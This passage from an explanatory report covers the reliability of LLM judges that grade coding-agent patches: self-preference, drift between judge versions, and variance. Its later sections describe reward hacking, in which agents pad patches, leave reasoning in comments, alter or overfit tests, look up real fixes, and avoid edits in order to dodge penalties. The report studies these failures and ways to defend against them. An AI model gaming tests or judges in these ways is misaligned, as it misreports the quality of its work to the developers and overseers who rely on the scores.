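Breaking a general verdict into narrower questions may also reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on answers that two benchmark judges had scored as nearly equal. The answers responded to 100 general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. More capable models were not reliably less biased, but having the judges compare the answers on separate qualities reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

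A judge can sometimes score several narrow criteria in one call. On instructions that a program could check, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges were given one criterion at a time than when they were given the whole list. They also found considerably more self-preference in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading, so the number of calls probably matters less than the format.

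The same study found that, in medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, and stronger for criteria that described a fault than for those that described a strength. For a patch, "new code calls the existing helper" may therefore produce less bias than "new code duplicates the existing helper", although nobody has tested this on code. In the study, removing criteria on which judges disagreed also reduced the bias, but doing so in a mergeability rubric could remove the design criteria that tests cannot check.

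## Keeping scores comparable when the judge or rubric changes

An agent's score can change from one month to the next even if the agent writes exactly the same code. The judge may reach a different verdict on a second reading, somebody may have edited its prompt, its developer may have released a new version, or the benchmark may have new tasks and criteria. An evaluator can measure each effect by changing one thing at a time:

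| What changes | What stays the same | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Patches, judge model, prompt, rubric | Grade the same patches twice |
| The wording of the prompt | Patches, judge model, rubric | Grade the same patches with both wordings |
| The judge model | Patches, prompt, rubric | Grade the same patches with both models |
| The rubric | Patches, judge model | Grade the same patches with both rubrics |
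| The tasks | Agents, judge model, grading standard | Run the same agents on both sets of tasks |

### Repeated runs of the same judge

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues also showed each pair of answers to their judges twice, with identical prompts and settings. The table shows how often the two verdicts matched:

| Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
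| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.6% | 65.8% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 91.4% | 70.6% |
| GPT model | 85.1% | 92.6% | 69.9% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's verdicts on tests were no more repeatable than coin tosses, which would match 50% of the time. The GPT row is doubtful because all 36 of the GPT judge's overall rates, with and without prompt cues, are within 2.5 points of Qwen3-4B's, and the accuracy figures for the same two judges also appear to contain an error.

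How consistently a judge repeats its verdicts depends on the judge and on how hard the question is. Qwen3-4B repeated 92% of its verdicts on easy code-writing pairs but 77% on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never changed its verdict on SWE Atlas's rubric items.

A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. When a note described the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's repeatability on tests rose from 50% to 81%. Its accuracy, averaged over both orders, stayed at 50% because it chose the answer described as confident almost every time.

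Taking a majority vote over repeated runs may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this with the small model Qwen3-1.7B on pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. A single verdict was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5%, and a majority of five 48.2%. Voting added little because the model mostly made the same mistakes each time.

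### Edits to the prompt

A small edit to a judge's prompt can make it stricter even if the model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to trace changes in evaluation scores, tests this with a prompt that tells the judge to choose the lower score when two seem to fit. Suppose two scores, one point apart, seem to fit 30% of patches, and the judge used to choose the higher one half the time. The new instruction would lower its average by 0.15 points, and anyone unaware of the edit might think the agents had got worse.

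Evaluators often edit a judge's prompt to fix mistakes they have noticed. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that such edits can also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. An evaluator should therefore test each edit on a full set of stored patches, including those the judge already graded correctly.

### A new version of the judge

A judge that gives consistent scores across repeated runs can still give very different scores when its model version changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same research papers. The share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between versions of Claude Opus and 53 between versions of Gemini, while repeated runs of one version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

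Newer versions are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three pairs of open models, mainly on research proposals in machine learning. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

| Change in the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Scores rise or fall together and keep their order | Adjust the scores or the pass mark |
| Some items change places | Regrade everything with one judge |
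| Most items get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, which changed how the proposals ranked. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of Mistral-Small 3.2's scores but had no effect on the older version's, so a prompt tested on one version may work differently on the next.

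The same models changed in other ways on code. Zhang and Yang had them score 48 short Python programs, half of which contained a planted bug. Mistral's average rose from 5.04 to 6.83, but its scores no longer bunched at one value. Qwen's barely changed. Gemma became much better at separating sound programs from buggy ones. An evaluator therefore has to test a new judge on patches, even if somebody has already tested it on other material. This experiment is also small, and it had no repeated passes, so we can't tell how much of the change in order was random.

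For closed models, the most useful comparison is between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which both scored 220 of the proposals. With a pass mark of 6, the two versions reached different pass/fail results on 33% of them. Adjusting the old scores to match the new judge's stricter scale reduced this to 19%. When Zhang and Yang selected the top 30% of proposals with each version, changing the version replaced 27% of the selection. Running GPT-5.5 twice replaced 18%, so only about nine percentage points of the turnover were due to the new version.

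The same calculation gives 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These imply total turnovers of about 38%, 52% and 34%. They do not match the paper's main results, which give 37%, 39% and 59%. The new Mistral also produces many ties, so its selection depends heavily on how the evaluator breaks them. The evidence that rankings changed is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much they changed.

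Part of the change in scores comes from changes in the judges' assessments. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the old and new explanations wherever a score had moved by at least one point. For Gemma and Mistral, over 80% of these cases involved a different assessment, not just a different score for the same assessment. Moving the pass mark cannot correct for differences in which faults a judge identifies.

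A judge's verdicts can change even when its accuracy does not. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models and found that their accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 points. But two judges that are each right on 80% of pairs can disagree on up to 40% of them if their mistakes fall on different pairs.

### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

Scores are hard to compare when the benchmark itself changes, as FrontierCode has. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use. Suppose this rule affects 4% of an agent's runs, which would otherwise have averaged 75%. The agent's score falls by three percentage points even though its patches are the same. An evaluator can measure the effect of a rule like this exactly by scoring the same runs with and without it.

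Version 2.0, released in October 2026, changed much more. It has 43% more blocking criteria and draws on 55% more repositories. On average, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning effort:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
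| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth. Scores fell by 9 to 26 points, so a single number can't be used to convert scores between versions. For example, Opus 5.5 fell by 9.1 points. Adding 9.1 points to Kimi K3's new score would give 26.8%, but its old score was 44.2%.

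Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that the company trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. The benefit of Cognition's training therefore seems to have carried over, and SWE-2's score seems to have fallen mainly because the new version is also harder for its base model.

The tasks and the criteria changed at the same time, so the total scores do not show which caused the fall. Larger tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, and extra blockers can cause a patch that would have passed before to score zero.

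To separate the effect of the new criteria from that of the new tasks, Cognition could have maintainers write version 2.0-style criteria for some of the old tasks and regrade stored patches with them. If Opus 5.5's score on those patches fell from 54.6% to 50.0%, the criteria would account for roughly 4.6 points of its 9.1-point drop and the tasks for the other 4.5. Several maintainers should write the new criteria, because even rubrics written to the same standard can score a patch differently.

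Epoch AI lists the two versions as separate benchmarks, which keeps readers from mistaking the fall in scores for a loss of ability. Readers also need to know which tasks a score covers, because Lu and colleagues divided the original benchmark into nested subsets of 50, 100 and 150 tasks, with the hardest tasks in the smallest. The version 1.1 scores in the table are for the 100-task subset, so they are not directly comparable with scores on all 150 tasks.

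The best score on version 2.0 is now 49.1%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Comparing it with Cognition's figure for Opus 5.5 assumes both companies ran and graded the agents the same way.

### Freezing and publishing the configuration

Before publishing any scores, an evaluator should fix the judge configuration and give it a version number. The published record should include:

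- the exact model version, with its date;
- the full prompt and rubric, and the files or tools the judge receives;
- the reasoning effort and the settings that control randomness;
- the rule for extracting a verdict from a reply, and what happens when that fails.

Reasoning effort belongs on the list because its effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites research in which the effect of changing it on judges varied by model family.

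The rule for failed replies can also change scores. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated which of two answers was better. If the software could not read a judge's opening verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers had not saved the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the measured improvement came from the debate and how much from this rule. An evaluator who saves the raw replies can rerun the extraction without calling the judge again.

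Even a model version with a fixed date may change, because, as Zhang and Yang point out, a provider can alter how it runs a closed model without announcing it. An evaluator can keep a copy of an open model. With a closed model, the evaluator could regrade a small stored set of patches every month to see whether the scores have moved by more than they do on a repeat run.

### A bridge of 200 stored patches

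Sooner or later the evaluator has to replace the judge, often because its developer withdraws it. While both judges are still available, they should grade the same stored patches with the same prompt and rubric. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks and has kept one patch per task from each of four agents, 200 in all. With invented scores out of ten:

| Agent | Old judge | New judge | New judge plus 0.8 |
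|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Q | 6.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| R | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| S | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Average | 6.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

The new judge is 0.8 points stricter on average, and adding 0.8 to its scores makes the averages match. But Q is still ahead of P, whereas the old judge put P ahead. The constant cancels out when one agent's score is subtracted from another's:

(6.2 + 0.8) − (6.0 + 0.8) = 0.2

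The evaluator could instead fit a curve that converts each patch's new score into an old one. If higher new scores always convert to higher old ones, the curve still cannot change the order of any two patches. Zhang and Yang prove that this limitation matters whenever two judges give the same qualities different relative weights and the patches are varied enough.

For example, one patch scores 9 for robustness and 5 for readability, and another scores 6 and 8. The old judge gives robustness 70% of the weight and readability 30%, so the patches get 7.8 and 6.6 overall. The new judge gives robustness 40% and readability 60%, so the patches get 6.6 and 7.2. To restore the old order, the conversion would have to rank the first patch above the second even though its new score is lower.

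The evaluator should also check whether the change in ranking could be due to chance. Suppose P's lead over Q has a standard deviation of 2 points across the 50 tasks under each judge. The 95% interval around either judge's average is then about ±0.55, so neither P's lead of 0.4 nor Q's lead of 0.2 is significant. The difference between the judges can still be significant. Their estimates of the lead differ by 0.6 points, and if that difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across tasks, its interval is 0.6 ± 0.4, which excludes zero. The evaluator could then say that the judges treat P and Q differently, but not which agent is better.

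Individual verdicts need a separate check. Say the old judge accepts 110 of the 200 patches and the new one accepts 90, with 80 accepted by both. The acceptance rate has fallen by only 10 points, but 40 verdicts have changed, 30 from accept to reject and 10 from reject to accept. If grading the patches twice with the old judge changes 12 verdicts, most of those 40 changes are due to the new judge.

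An evaluator can decide which judge to trust by comparing each judge's scores with maintainers' grades for the same patches. If the new judge agrees with the maintainers more often, the evaluator can adopt it, regrade every agent's stored patches and publish a new table. The old scores should stay in a separate table, because combining them with the new ones would make the change of judge look like a change in the agents' performance.

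The stored set has to be large and varied. Zhang and Yang suggest that about 24 items, including both good and bad ones, are usually enough to detect a serious fault in a new judge. That is too few to estimate the size of a change. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed about whether to accept 12.5% of 48 specially chosen proposals, compared with 33% of the larger set.

### New agents on old patches

Regrading stored patches shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether it can grade a new agent's work. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this by keeping the judges fixed and changing the agent. Thirty-five configurations of mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that works with many models, wrote patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Li compared three judges' grades for these patches with test results. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted patches that had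 failed the tests.

Li compared 20 pairs of successive configurations using each of the three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the test results could not confirm. Some of these improvements may have been real, since a test on 250 tasks can miss a small gain, but the judge's verdicts alone would have made them look certain.

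Correcting the new agent's score with the judge's old error rates can make matters worse. Suppose both the old agent and the new one solve 50% of tasks. The judge accepts 80% of working patches from either agent, but 30% of the old agent's failures and 40% of the new one's. It therefore accepts 55% of the old agent's patches and 60% of the new one's, a false gain of five points. Putting the old error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the new agent

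(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.60

The true figure is 0.50, so the correction doubles the false gain to ten points. In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points, though part of the increase came from random error in the estimated rates.

PPI++ avoids this problem because it uses labels for the new agent's own patches, but the judge may not reduce labelling by much. With 80 labelled tasks, Li found that adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval around the difference between two versions by only 5%.

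### Uncertainty over tasks, runs and verdicts

A published score has at least three sources of random error. Another set of tasks might have been easier, the agent might have written better patches on another attempt, and the judge might have graded the same patches differently. If these are independent, the variance of an average score is approximately

σ²(tasks) / n + σ²(runs) / (n × r) + σ²(verdicts) / (n × r × j)

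where n is the number of tasks, r the number of attempts per task and j the number of times the judge grades each patch. Each σ is the standard deviation from that source.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, with five attempts at each and one verdict per patch. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 35 percentage points between tasks, 30 between attempts at the same task and 10 between verdicts on the same patch. These contribute 12.25, 1.8 and 0.2 to the variance of the mean score, so the 95% interval is about ±7.4 points. Grading every patch five times would leave the interval at about ±7.4, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to about ±5.2.

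To estimate the interval from real data, the evaluator can repeatedly draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score each time. Each task drawn should bring all its attempts and verdicts with it, because patches for the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When comparing two agents, the evaluator should resample the differences between their scores on each task, which removes much of the variation due to task difficulty.

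None of these terms includes a consistent error by the judge. If a new version scores every patch five points too low, its repeated verdicts will agree closely and the interval will stay narrow around the wrong score. The evaluator should therefore report the interval together with the judge's error against maintainers' grades and the number of patches the maintainers graded.

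## What happens when agents are optimised against the judge

Besides measuring an agent's performance, developers can use a judge's scores to pick the best of many patches for a task, or to train an agent to produce more patches like the highest-scoring one. Both uses make the judge's errors matter more than they do in an ordinary evaluation. An error that inflates the score of one patch in 200 barely changes an agent's average, but a search for the highest score may select that patch, and training may make such patches common. Raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure is called reward hacking.

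### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the credit the judge consistently gives for something irrelevant, such as long comments. Noise is the part of the score that changes at random between gradings. By one definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

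Suppose an agent writes four patches for the kernS bug, with these invented values:

| Patch | True quality | Bias | Noise | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 6.8 |
| Q | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| R | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 7.7 |
| S | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

The judge picks R, although P and Q are both better. The winner's score becomes more inflated as the number of patches grows. If the agent writes 16 patches, and true quality, bias and noise are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the highest-scoring patch is on average about 2.5 points above the mean. True quality accounts for 1.25 of those points, bias for 0.80 and noise for 0.45. The chosen patch is still better than a random one, which is why Raghavendra and colleagues could use rubric scores to pick the best of 16 patches. But its score makes the improvement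 look twice as large as it is.

Rare, large errors do more harm. If a judge wrongly adds five points to one patch in 200, the average score rises by 0.025 points. But a set of 16 patches has an 8% chance of containing at least one such error, and a set of 200 has a 63% chance. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether a coding agent had resolved an issue, then used the predictions to choose among up to 32 attempts. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could choose worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single wrongly high score was enough to make a model choose a failed attempt.

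Noise affects training differently from choosing. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times, a judge or a set of tests scores each attempt, and software adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Noise favours different code each time, so it largely cancels out over thousands of adjustments, while bias builds up because it favours the same code every time. If long comments add half a point to a patch's score, and training raises the share of patches with long comments from 10% to 90%, the average score rises by 0.4 points with no change in quality. A judge that scores every patch one point too high does no such harm, because the agent gets the extra point whatever code it writes.

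A judge can agree closely with maintainers and still fail as a training target. If it overvalues a feature that only 2% of the patches in the validation set have, the error hardly affects the agreement rate. But training against that judge can produce an agent whose patches nearly all have the feature.

Shum and colleagues found that the usual checks can miss differences between predictors that matter in training. Two of their predictors were almost equally good at choosing the best attempt, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but training was smooth against one and became unstable and collapsed against the other. The predictor that worked in training had an AUROC 0.095 higher and was about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the actual share of attempts that succeeded. Developers should therefore check both AUROC and calibration before training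 on a judge's scores, although these predictors graded only correctness, not style.

### Planted biases

True quality is hard to observe, so Wang and colleagues planted biases of a known size by adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature: particular words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on instruction following and medical questions, with one planted bias per run.

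In six of the eight runs, the feature spread through the model's responses while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The self-praise bonus did the most damage on medical questions. The model scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

Reward hacking began as early as step 68 of training and as late as step 478. It began sooner when the exploited feature was about as common in good responses as in bad ones, and later when it was rarer in good ones. Training that reinforces good responses also reinforces the features that tend to appear in them. Good patches often have helpful comments, so an agent might quickly learn to exploit a judge that overvalues comments.

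The experiment probably exaggerates how fast this happens, because a 0.5 bonus is large when the researchers counted any response with an ordinary score above 0.5 as successful. No hacking appeared in the other two runs, perhaps because the features were too rare for the model to find by chance. A short training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### The 85.8% and 78.4% results

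The most detailed study of reward hacking with rubrics used medical and scientific text, not code. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubric scores from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), none of them used in training, graded the results.

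With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. In the medical run, the share of these that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for claims that the answers never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Splitting compound criteria in code rubrics could reduce the first kind of mistake. For example, "The patch fixes the crash and adds a test for it" should be two criteria, so that a judge cannot give full credit to a patch that does only one of these.

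A better judge did not solve the whole problem. The panel compared medical answers from the model trained with the stronger judge against answers from the original model. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's average grades without the rubric had changed as follows:

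| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria against errors and unwanted content, down from 51.6%. Even if it had failed all of the latter, its total score would have dropped by only about 4 points, compared with a gain of about 13 from the presence criteria.

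Adding material is an easy way to score higher under such a rubric. The trained model's answers grew much longer and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational because they did not train another model on rebalanced rubrics. Models also judged the comparison without the rubric, and they may favour short answers, but this is less likely to explain the fall in factual correctness. The effect was weaker for science, where the trained model still won 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric under the stronger judge.

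A code rubric could have the same imbalance. Criteria such as "adds tests", "handles unusual inputs" and "documents the change" all reward additions, so an agent might meet them by making every patch three times as long. It is unknown whether agents trained on code rubrics would do this to the same extent, since the medical study cannot show it.

### What developers report about coding agents

Most direct evidence from coding agents comes from companies' accounts of their own training, which give few measurements. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model with rewards for correct code, coding style and communication. During training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used no tool except the terminal. Cursor responded by adding further rewards for behaviour. The comments are a clear case of code getting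 worse during training that partly rewarded style, but Cursor does not trace them to a particular reward.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give the example of models that split code into artificially small functions to score well on a complexity measure. Each function looks simple, but a reader has to follow the logic through many more of them. An ordinary program computes this measure, so replacing a model judge with an automatic quality check does not remove the problem.

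They also describe a case from training on real users' reactions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often. The share of responses with edits fell, which the developers noticed through monitoring, and they changed the reward.

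The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that judges grading websites from their source code could be gamed with longer code. The team developed a judge that operates the finished page in a browser, which is harder to game this way because extra code raises the score only if it makes the page work better. This approach would not work for readability, which has no visible effect on a running program.

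Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes training a model with a reward for correctness and penalties for needless complexity, duplicated code, dead code and departures from a project's usual patterns. The company reports that the resulting model, Lumen Outpost, scored 5.6 percentage points higher on Slop-Bench than the model Cosine started from. This shows that training on quality can raise a quality score. It is weaker evidence that maintainers would prefer the code, because reward hacking could also raise scores on a benchmark that measures the same qualities as the reward.

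SWE-2's score fell sharply between versions of FrontierCode, but its base model's score fell by about as much, so the drop alone is not evidence of gaming. None of these reports includes a version of the medical experiment for code, which would involve training an agent on a quality rubric and then having maintainers compare its patches blind with the original agent's.

### Gaming tests and gaming judges

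Agents also game tests. An agent may look up the real fix, alter the tests or write code that handles only the cases it expects the tests to check. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) found that nearly every model it examined tried to game the tests, even in an environment hardened against this. Cursor had the same problem when it trained Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks with tests as the reward.

In the Qwen Team's training records, agents fitted their code too closely to visible tests in 30% of attempts, and 52% of those attempts succeeded, compared with an average of 60%. Agents retrieved the solution in 4% of attempts, and 72% of those succeeded. These figures do not show how much each shortcut helped, because agents may use some of them mainly on hard tasks.

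Gaming a judge works on the same principle, since in both cases the agent benefits from something that the reward fails to check. The weaknesses differ, however:

| | Tests | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code that handles only the tested inputs | Passes | The judge can notice it |
| A reassuring comment | Has no effect | Can raise the score |
| A bug that shows only when the code runs | Fails if a test covers it | The judge may miss it |
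| Unnecessary extra code | Passes if nothing breaks | Depends on the judge and rubric |

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) supports the first row. The researchers gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, and found that a model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases. Adding hidden tests improved detection very little. But the judge's only task was to look for cheating, and the experiment did not train agents to evade it. An agent rewarded for a high grade from the same judge might learn to cheat in less obvious ways.

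The Qwen Team instead used a model judge to remove training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match them, and a monitoring system to track what agents did during each attempt. With both in place, the share of benchmark tasks that agents solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These results do not separate the effects of the judge and the monitoring, but they show that checking how an agent arrived at its patch can catch problems that are not visible in the final code.

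### Combining tests with a judge

If a patch has to satisfy both tests and a judge, a trick that works on only one of them is not enough. The rule for combining the two matters, because simple averaging could let an attractive patch make up for failing tests. In *SWE-RM*, the predictor gives a score from 0 to 1, and the reward is

- 1 + score, if the patch passes the tests;
- score, if it fails;
- −0.5 + score, if the agent does not finish.

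A failing patch can therefore never earn more than a passing one. Within each group, the score still distinguishes better attempts from worse ones, which tests alone cannot do. An agent trained on this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. With 500 tasks, a three-point gap could partly be chance, but the combined reward also did better on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. An agent trained on a poorly calibrated predictor solved only 15% of Terminal-Bench, half the share solved by the agent trained on tests. The predictor judged correctness, so these results don't show that adding a quality judge produces more readable code.

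The combination gives less protection as the agent improves. If every attempt at a task passes the tests, only the judge's score separates them. A common training method, GRPO, then magnifies the differences. For each attempt it calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose one of four attempts works, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The working attempt has an advantage of about 1.73. If all four work and the judge's scores are 0.84, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, the first attempt's advantage is also about 1.73. A difference of 0.04, which might come from a comment or from chance, then counts as much as the difference between working and broken code. Cursor left out the division by the standard deviation for this reason. A developer could also ignore score differences no larger than those between repeated gradings of the same patch.

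### Held-out judges and human review

A held-out judge grades the agent's work during training, but its scores are not used in the reward. If its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, the agent is probably learning to score well with the training judge rather than to do better work. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded a separate set of answers. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. Sonnet's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. A constant difference in strictness cannot explain why one score fell while the other rose. A developer tracking both scores could stop training when the held-out judge's score peaks.

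The method fails if the held-out judge shares the training judge's weaknesses. In the medical study by Mahmoud and colleagues, even a panel of three strong models approved of the trained model's answers as long as the panel graded with the rubric. A held-out check should therefore change the question as well as the judge, for example by giving the judge no criteria and asking whether a maintainer would merge the patch. Wang and colleagues also found that some models trained to exploit a planted bias lost little on a general benchmark graded by another model, possibly because that grader rewarded the same features. If a developer keeps revising the reward to raise the held-out score, that score also becomes an optimisation target.

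Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, have the model write answers, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The signal can show when to stop training with a weak judge, but it cannot reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because it is computed from that rubric.

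Maintainers can catch faults that every model overlooks. None of these studies measures how often they would need to review an agent's work during training, but the method is straightforward. Suppose they grade 100 patches from each of three stages of training, without knowing the stage or the judge's verdicts:

| | Before training | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 50% | 65% | 80% |
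| Maintainers accept | 40% | 50% | 42% |

The fall from 50% to 42% could be chance. But the gap between the judge and the maintainers has grown from 15 to 38 points since the halfway stage, which is very unlikely to be chance with this many patches. The developer should return to the halfway version and read the patches that only the judge accepted.

Users can provide a similar check. Jackson and colleagues report that, in a test of a Composer model trained on users' reactions, edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. They argue that fooling real users is harder than gaming a simulated task, because the users are trying to get something done. But a user who keeps an edit may not have considered how hard it will be to maintain.

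### Criteria that penalise excess

Penalties for unnecessary material address the imbalance in the medical rubrics. Suppose padding a patch makes it meet two more presence criteria, worth one point each, but fail a criterion against unnecessary changes. If that criterion is worth one point, padding still raises the score by one point. If it is worth three, padding lowers the score by one, and if it is a blocker, the patch scores zero.

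Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such criteria but have not tested the effect. Cosine's penalties are the nearest example from code, though its evidence has the limits already described. But an agent that loses points for every added line may leave out a test or a check that the patch needs, much as Composer avoided penalties by not editing. A rubric therefore has to reward necessary additions and penalise the rest, and which additions are necessary depends on the task.

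### Rubric Dropout

The method that gives *Rubric Dropout* its name leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. Every attempt at the same prompt faces the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The model can no longer count on a reward for the same trick every time. The table gives the held-out judge's scores for Qwen3-8B:

| | Highest score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
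|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about 50% left out | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about 50% left out | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised the later science scores by seven points and slowed their decline, but did not stop it. By step 600 the score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping training at the peak would have helped far more, since even the run without dropout reached 67.5%. Dropout needs no extra grading, so it is most useful to a developer who cannot run frequent checks with a stronger judge.

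Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria with slightly different wording all reward comments, and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together, which would remove all three in half the steps. This improved the held-out scores further.

The method has not been tested on code, where a developer would probably want to keep blockers in place at every step. Leaving out the criterion that the tests pass, for instance, would reward broken patches. Dropout also cannot add a missing criterion, so it would not correct a rubric that never penalises excess.

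### RubricArmor and ImpossibleRubrics

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to look for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts, similar to FrontierCode's hack reports. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

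The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. The revised rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one attempt. On the two sets of coding questions, the gain over one-attempt rubrics was only about three points. Models trained on the revised rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. This is consistent with less reward hacking, although better rubrics could improve training in other ways. The attacking model may also miss defects that an agent in training would find, because the agent makes far more attempts.

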